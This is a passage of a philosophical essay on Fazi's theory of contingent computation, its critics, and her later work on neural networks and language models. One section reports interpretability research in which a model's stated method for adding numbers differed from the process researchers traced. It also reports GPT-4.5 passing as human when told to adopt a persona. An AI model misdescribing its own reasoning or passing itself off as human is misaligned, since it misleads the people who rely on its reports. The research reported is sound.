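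On this view, the truth about a computation can depend on what someone has carried out so far. In a passage that Hansen quotes, Cavia therefore attributes the indeterminacy Fazi describes to "the temporal nature of decision procedures" rather than to an incomplete set of axioms. Hansen welcomes the proposal but would speak of process instead of time, because he thinks time arises from the succession of events.

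In the interview *AA Cavia on Summoning Worlds* (Bauman, 2025), Cavia says that contingency remains until someone "bears witness to a truth" through a program. He names Fazi's book as a treatment of the aesthetic side of this idea. But for Cavia, contingency ends once a program has realised the truth, while Fazi writes that formalisation "never exhausts indeterminacy" (p. 129). His model of computation also has much less room for axioms. The publisher's description of *Logiciel* (Cavia, 2022) contrasts his inference-based view of logic with the picture of a universal machine guided by axiomatic rules. Fazi had deliberately looked for contingency in those rules.

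Cavia's proposal explains better than Fazi's does why it matters that a computation actually runs, but it doesn't cover every computation. Intuitionists accept that a question is decidable when there is a method sure to answer it, and one such method finds the sum of 2 and 3 in eight moves. The proposal works best for programs whose outcome nobody knows how to determine. To a mathematician who isn't an intuitionist, the indeterminacy of these programs will look like the unknowability that Fazi says she does not mean.

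### Whether the two accounts fit together

Díaz Alva thinks Fazi and Hansen can both be right. He reads Hansen as describing computational media, which take in and add to the real potentiality of the world, and Fazi as describing computational operations, which draw on pure potentiality. He argues, against Fazi's 2016 review, that Hansen's theory also concerns what technology is. A sensor that records the air quality in a street every second produces data that later events can take in, even if no one ever looks at them.

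This makes Hansen a defender of the internality thesis only if the thesis is interpreted loosely. A barometer with a pen and a paper drum also adds a record of the world to the world, but it computes nothing. In both cases, the novelty comes from sensing and recording.

Hansen rejects the division of labour because he thinks there are no computational operations apart from physical acts. He proposes instead that formal contingency is one part of the contingency of the whole process. To explain how it enters that process, he uses Whitehead's concept of a proposition, a possibility that attaches to particular things and that a later event may or may not take up. For example, "this soup could be saltier" is a proposition, whereas saltiness in general is what Whitehead calls an eternal object. Hansen suggests that the formal possibilities of a computation similarly take effect as proposals about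 what a particular situation could become next.

*Media Theory* published Fazi's response to Díaz Alva in the same issue as Hansen's article. She doesn't mention Hansen in it or discuss the idea that the two accounts are complementary, so she doesn't answer his objections. But she describes the indeterminacy of computation as its "pure potential", and as prior to any application of computing to life, art, society or culture, which suggests that she would reject his terms.

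### The wider reception

Other writers have more often used the book as a starting point than tested its claims. Cecchetto's collection *My Computer Was a Computer* (2022) gathers essays that respond to Fazi, the "catalyst" of its subtitle. The collection's description starts from the premise that computation is "singularly generative", and the essays use her ideas to discuss race, intelligence and data compression, among other subjects. The contributors don't all agree with her. Cavia's proposal about time comes from this collection, as does an essay by the media archaeologist Wolfgang Ernst, who, according to Hansen, insists that computation is physical at its core.

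An academic reviewer praised the book in 2021 for starting a new conversation between continental and analytic philosophy, but defended Deleuze against it and doubted whether it arrives at an aesthetics of the real. The reviewer also thought Fazi closer than she realises to Quentin Meillassoux, the French philosopher who argues that nothing, including the laws of nature, has to be as it is. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how they differ. Meillassoux thinks those laws could change at any moment for no reason, while the preset rule in Fazi's account stays the same. The reviewer also credits her with showing that computers can behave in ways people cannot predict, a kind of contingency that her account excludes. Booksellers' pages for the book quote warmer praise, including "brilliantly original", but these are promotional endorsements.

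Aden Evens takes the opposite position to Fazi's in *The Digital and Its Discontents* (2024). In his review, Sack places both books in a debate he traces to Meillassoux. For Evens, contingency "puts everything in touch with everything else", and digital machines exclude it because they consist of bits governed by strict rules. He considers the idea of a digital contingency and finds it lacking. Sack replies that programmers keep the parts of a program apart so that one failure doesn't bring down the rest, and that Evens has mistaken this habit of good design for the nature of the digital.

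Evens and Fazi partly mean different things by contingency. For Evens, it requires contact with everything outside, so a self-contained procedure lacks it by definition, while Fazi's contingency requires no outside. They also disagree about whether the digital leaves a remainder. Evens, as Sack quotes him, describes a world stripped of "the irreducible, the remaindered", whereas Fazi finds a residue of infinity in every computation. Turing's theorem supports Fazi's position if the question is about digital machines in general, since no such machine can answer every question about what the others will do.

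## What Fazi later argued about machine learning and generative AI

The argument of *Contingent Computation* covers every program, so it applies equally to the computers of the 1950s and today. Fazi's later articles discuss particular technologies, first chess computers and trading algorithms, then neural networks, and then language models.

### Novelty without imitation

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. A machine does well if a questioner can't tell its written answers from a person's. Fazi (2018), in *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, argues that this game made resemblance to people the standard of success in AI. She calls this the simulative paradigm. She finds it even in research on computational creativity, where people tend to call a program creative if its behavior would count as creative in a human. A competition sponsored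 by a Dartmouth College institute in 2017, for example, asked for software that produced stories, sonnets, jazz and dancing indistinguishable from human work.

Fazi asks instead about machines that do exactly what people built them to do. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second. Critics of technology call such calculation instrumental reason, the fitting of means to ends, and doubt that a machine can produce a new thought that way. Fazi notes that we judge people more generously. Odysseus was also fitting means to ends when he was tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them, but his trick was still inventive.

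The idea that following rules can produce novelty comes from the book, where what is new is an event. Here it is a kind of thinking, which is a larger claim because a computation could be a new event without being a thought. Deep Blue shows that a machine can find good moves by a route no person could follow, but whether that route is thought depends on what "thought" means. Fazi's (2021) *Introduction* to a group of articles on "algorithmic thought" treats the lack of an agreed definition as an advantage, because it allows different accounts of thinking for living things and machines.

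Programmers often can't explain how a trained network reaches its results. Fazi infers that we can't judge its learning by how well it simulates ours, and she calls this a crack in the simulative paradigm. But the questioner in Turing's game never looks inside the machine, so an opaque machine can play as well as a transparent one. Fazi also wrote that computers still couldn't pass Turing's test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted with a person and a program side by side picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. This result helps her wider case, because the program imitates human conversation well but works in a way no person does.

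People still judge language models by comparing them with humans. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a dispute between people who credit these models with human-like capacities and people who see only shallow pattern matching. Fazi would have both sides study what the models do before comparing them with humans.

### Explanation and translation

Fazi (2020) turns to deep learning in *Beyond Human*, which appeared in print in 2021. A deep neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new representation. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the final output is right. A person may recognise a handwritten zero by its upright oval shape, while a network trained on thousands of scanned zeros detects complex patterns of light and dark pixels that no programmer specified.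 Fazi holds that no person could have abstracted these patterns.

Fazi calls human and machine abstraction incommensurable. In Greek mathematics, two lengths are incommensurable if no unit measures both exactly, as with the side and diagonal of a square. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to successive scientific theories, whose terms may have no equivalents in each other. She applies it to people and machines because they have no common basis in experience. She therefore prefers to call AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, "non-human" rather than "superhuman", DeepMind's word for it.

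If she is right, much research on explainable AI has the wrong aim. A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, set out to pair more interpretable models with interfaces that would explain their decisions to users. Fazi objects that this treats explanation as translation. Kuhn had distinguished translation from interpretation, since someone can learn what a foreign term means even when their own language has no word for it. Fazi warns that researchers who open the black box may find nothing to translate, because no human representation of its workings was possible.

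Elsewhere in the article she says only that no adequate human representation exists "at present", which better research could change. Her argument supports this weaker claim, but not the claim that such a representation is impossible. Biologists can explain how a bat uses echoes to find an insect, even though no person has ever had a bat's experience of the world.

### Why incomputability does not explain opacity

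Fazi attributes the opacity of neural networks to non-linear calculation, representations spread over many units, and the very large number of variables involved. Readers of "Contingent Computation" might suppose that neural networks are hard to understand because they contain something incomputable, but Fazi doesn't argue this.

One pass through a simple network repeats the same formula at every layer:

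*h*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ + *b*ₖ)

Here *h*ₖ is the list of numbers entering layer *k*, *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ are numbers that training has fixed, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Language models have more elaborate layers, but one pass through them also always ends after a finite number of steps. A person with enough time could do it on paper, and would have the right answer without knowing why it was right. Fazi likewise says that merely displaying the calculation would hardly count as understanding it.

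Questions about every possible input are harder but can still be decidable. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256^784 forms, or about 10^1,888. A program could try them all to determine whether changing one pixel ever changes the network's answer. It would never finish in practice, but only because there are too many cases.

Undecidability arises when a program can run a network repeatedly, with unlimited memory and no fixed stopping point. No algorithm can tell, for all such systems, whether they will stop. The same is true of ordinary programs, including ones that are easy to read, so undecidability and opacity are different problems. A single pass through a trained network takes a number of steps known beforehand, but it is hard to explain what those steps accomplish.

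*Beyond Human* therefore keeps the book's demand to understand computation in its own terms, without assuming that it must be a reduced copy of human experience, but doesn't extend the book's argument from Turing. That demand is a sensible rule for research whether or not computation is contingent.

### How a language model adds

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to meet this demand in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from components that were easier to interpret, and traced which components influenced which on particular prompts. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the two pathways gave 95. The model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1 when it was asked how it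 had got the answer.

This supports Fazi's warning about translation, because the familiar explanation was easy to follow but didn't describe the process the researchers had traced. But the researchers did find a description that people can understand, so there was something to represent. In Kuhn's terms, they had interpreted the process without finding a ready-made equivalent for it.

The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It didn't explain how the model's attention mechanism determined which information to move between words, and it left some of the computation in error terms that they couldn't interpret. These gaps are consistent with Fazi's view that some machine abstractions have no human counterpart, but they don't establish it.

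### Three contrasts with generative AI

By 2024 readers were telling Fazi that her book had anticipated generative AI. In *Machines That Create* she welcomes the interest but distinguishes her claims about generativity, aesthetics and contingency from the popular ones.

The "generative" in "generative AI" refers to a kind of statistical model that learns how data are distributed, so that it can produce new data, such as a picture of a cat. A discriminative model instead estimates the probability of a label given some data, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat. Fazi argues that both kinds of model are generative, as is every other computation, because each brings itself into being.

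On aesthetics, Fazi describes three common reactions to machine-made work. Enthusiasts think the technology can't be stopped, and ignore the economic interests behind it. Defenders of the human think nothing can replace an author's authentic intention. Others accept that a machine may surprise us but hold that only social practice gives its output value. All three groups argue about artworks and their makers, whereas Fazi's aesthetics concerns how anything new becomes real, so a dull image is as good an example for her as a beautiful one.

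Her remarks on contingency extend the book's critique of computational empiricism. There she criticized "natural", "unconventional" and "non-classical" computing, such as genetic algorithms, which in her view reduce change to accidental variation. She now makes a similar case about machine learning, which uses networks inspired by the brain, infers its rules from large quantities of data and treats the indeterminate as the statistically probable. She also associates image generators that work by removing random noise with external contingency, which enters computing from outside.

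In 2024 Fazi writes that machine learning's strategies imitate those of people and that its networks attempt to mimic the brain. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier articles, which treated machine learning as a partial break from the simulative paradigm. She can hold both views if designers aim for imitation but the systems they train operate in an alien way. That is plausible, since aircraft designers once studied birds and built machines that fly quite differently.

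### A language model and a payroll program

The label "external" fits a network's training data better than its calculation. During training, a program measures the error in the network's output and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce it. Every adjustment follows a rule, just as a payroll program follows a rule when it multiplies hours by wages and subtracts tax. On Fazi's account, both programs have internal contingency and are generative. The payroll program also takes its data, the hours and wages, from the outside world.

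Fazi attributes contingency to all computation, so the book's thesis can't by itself distinguish a language model from a payroll program. To explain why only the language model can write a sonnet, one has to look at its training data, the structure of its network and the patterns it has learned. Fazi grants that generative AI is technically distinctive, but contingency isn't what makes it so. The success of generative AI doesn't vindicate the book either, because the truth of its thesis doesn't depend on whether anyone has built a language model.

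A mathematical discovery illustrates the same point. Fazi says in a note that the study of novelty in computation should include scientific discovery as well as art. In January 2026 two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved problem 728 in an online collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nat Sothanaphan explains the proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). The problem concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The systems proved that, for infinitely many such triples, *a* + *b* can exceed *n* by roughly any chosen multiple of log *n*, even when *a* and *b* are both sizeable fractions of *n*. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

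The proof was new in the ordinary sense, and it counts against the complaint that a computer returns only what people put into it, if "what people put into it" means what they already knew. It doesn't confirm Fazi's thesis, because a failed attempt would have been just as new in her sense, and so would checking the finished proof a second time. A program listing every possible proof would eventually have reached this one, but that doesn't refute her, because she never claimed that the result had to lie outside the rules.

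### Synthesis and the world inside a model

Fazi's work on synthesis comes closer to explaining what is special about language models. In *The Computational Search for Unity*, Fazi (2024) uses "synthetic" in its older sense of putting parts together into a whole, rather than the sense of "artificial" that people usually intend when they describe a model's output. She argues that a language model combines representations spread across its network into a stable, if imperfect, "representational reality" of its own. She draws mainly on Kant, who argued that the mind makes experience possible by uniting many separate representations.

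Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees with Fazi that the models produce real language through synthesis, but denies that each has a separate world. He quotes Fazi's remark that a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare" but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean, and answers with an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson. We can notice that a speaker has used a word oddly only if we understand most of what they say, so we would have no reason to call something a language if none of it could be translated. Since people do understand language models, Denson concludes that the models' words concern the world we share, though indirectly, through the people whose writing trained them.

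Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that a model builds "a representational world within". She adds that its unity is that of a structure, not a self, so her use of Kant doesn't imply that the model has a mind like ours.

Denson is more convincing about reference. If a model gives the wrong boiling point for water, its answer is wrong about water, not about something in a private world. But Fazi's claim about structure doesn't depend on a private world. A network can have its own way of organising what it has learned and still produce sentences about our world. Unlike the book's thesis, Fazi's structural claim also distinguishes a language model from a payroll program, which has no learned network of representations to unify.

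### Digital theory

*Digital Theory*, an open-access book by Fazi, Galloway and colleagues (2025), focuses even less on particular machines. It defines the digital as mediation through discrete units. In her chapter, Fazi asks what the digital is "in and of itself", apart from the media and culture built on it. She argues that all theory is digital, because to theorise is to abstract, and to abstract is to divide the world into distinct parts and join them again. She reaches a similar conclusion about thought. She distinguishes the digital from the computational, so she doesn't mean that thinking is calculation. Nor does she mean that the universe consists of digital information.

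Like the book, the chapter defends discreteness and refuses to reduce thought to sensation. It also takes from Whitehead the idea that there is no experience without abstraction. Its argument does not use contingency or incomputability.

Its broad use of "digital" causes a difficulty. A liquid thermometer abstracts temperature from everything else about a room, yet it represents temperature continuously. If singling out temperature is already a discrete cut, as Fazi could reply, then the thermometer is digital too, and the contrast with the abacus disappears.

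The chapter is also in tension with *Beyond Human*. If people and computers both think by dividing and recombining, they share at least one operation, which could be a starting point for comparing their abstractions. Fazi can still say that this operation produces very different abstractions in each, but that is a weaker claim than saying the two have no common measure.
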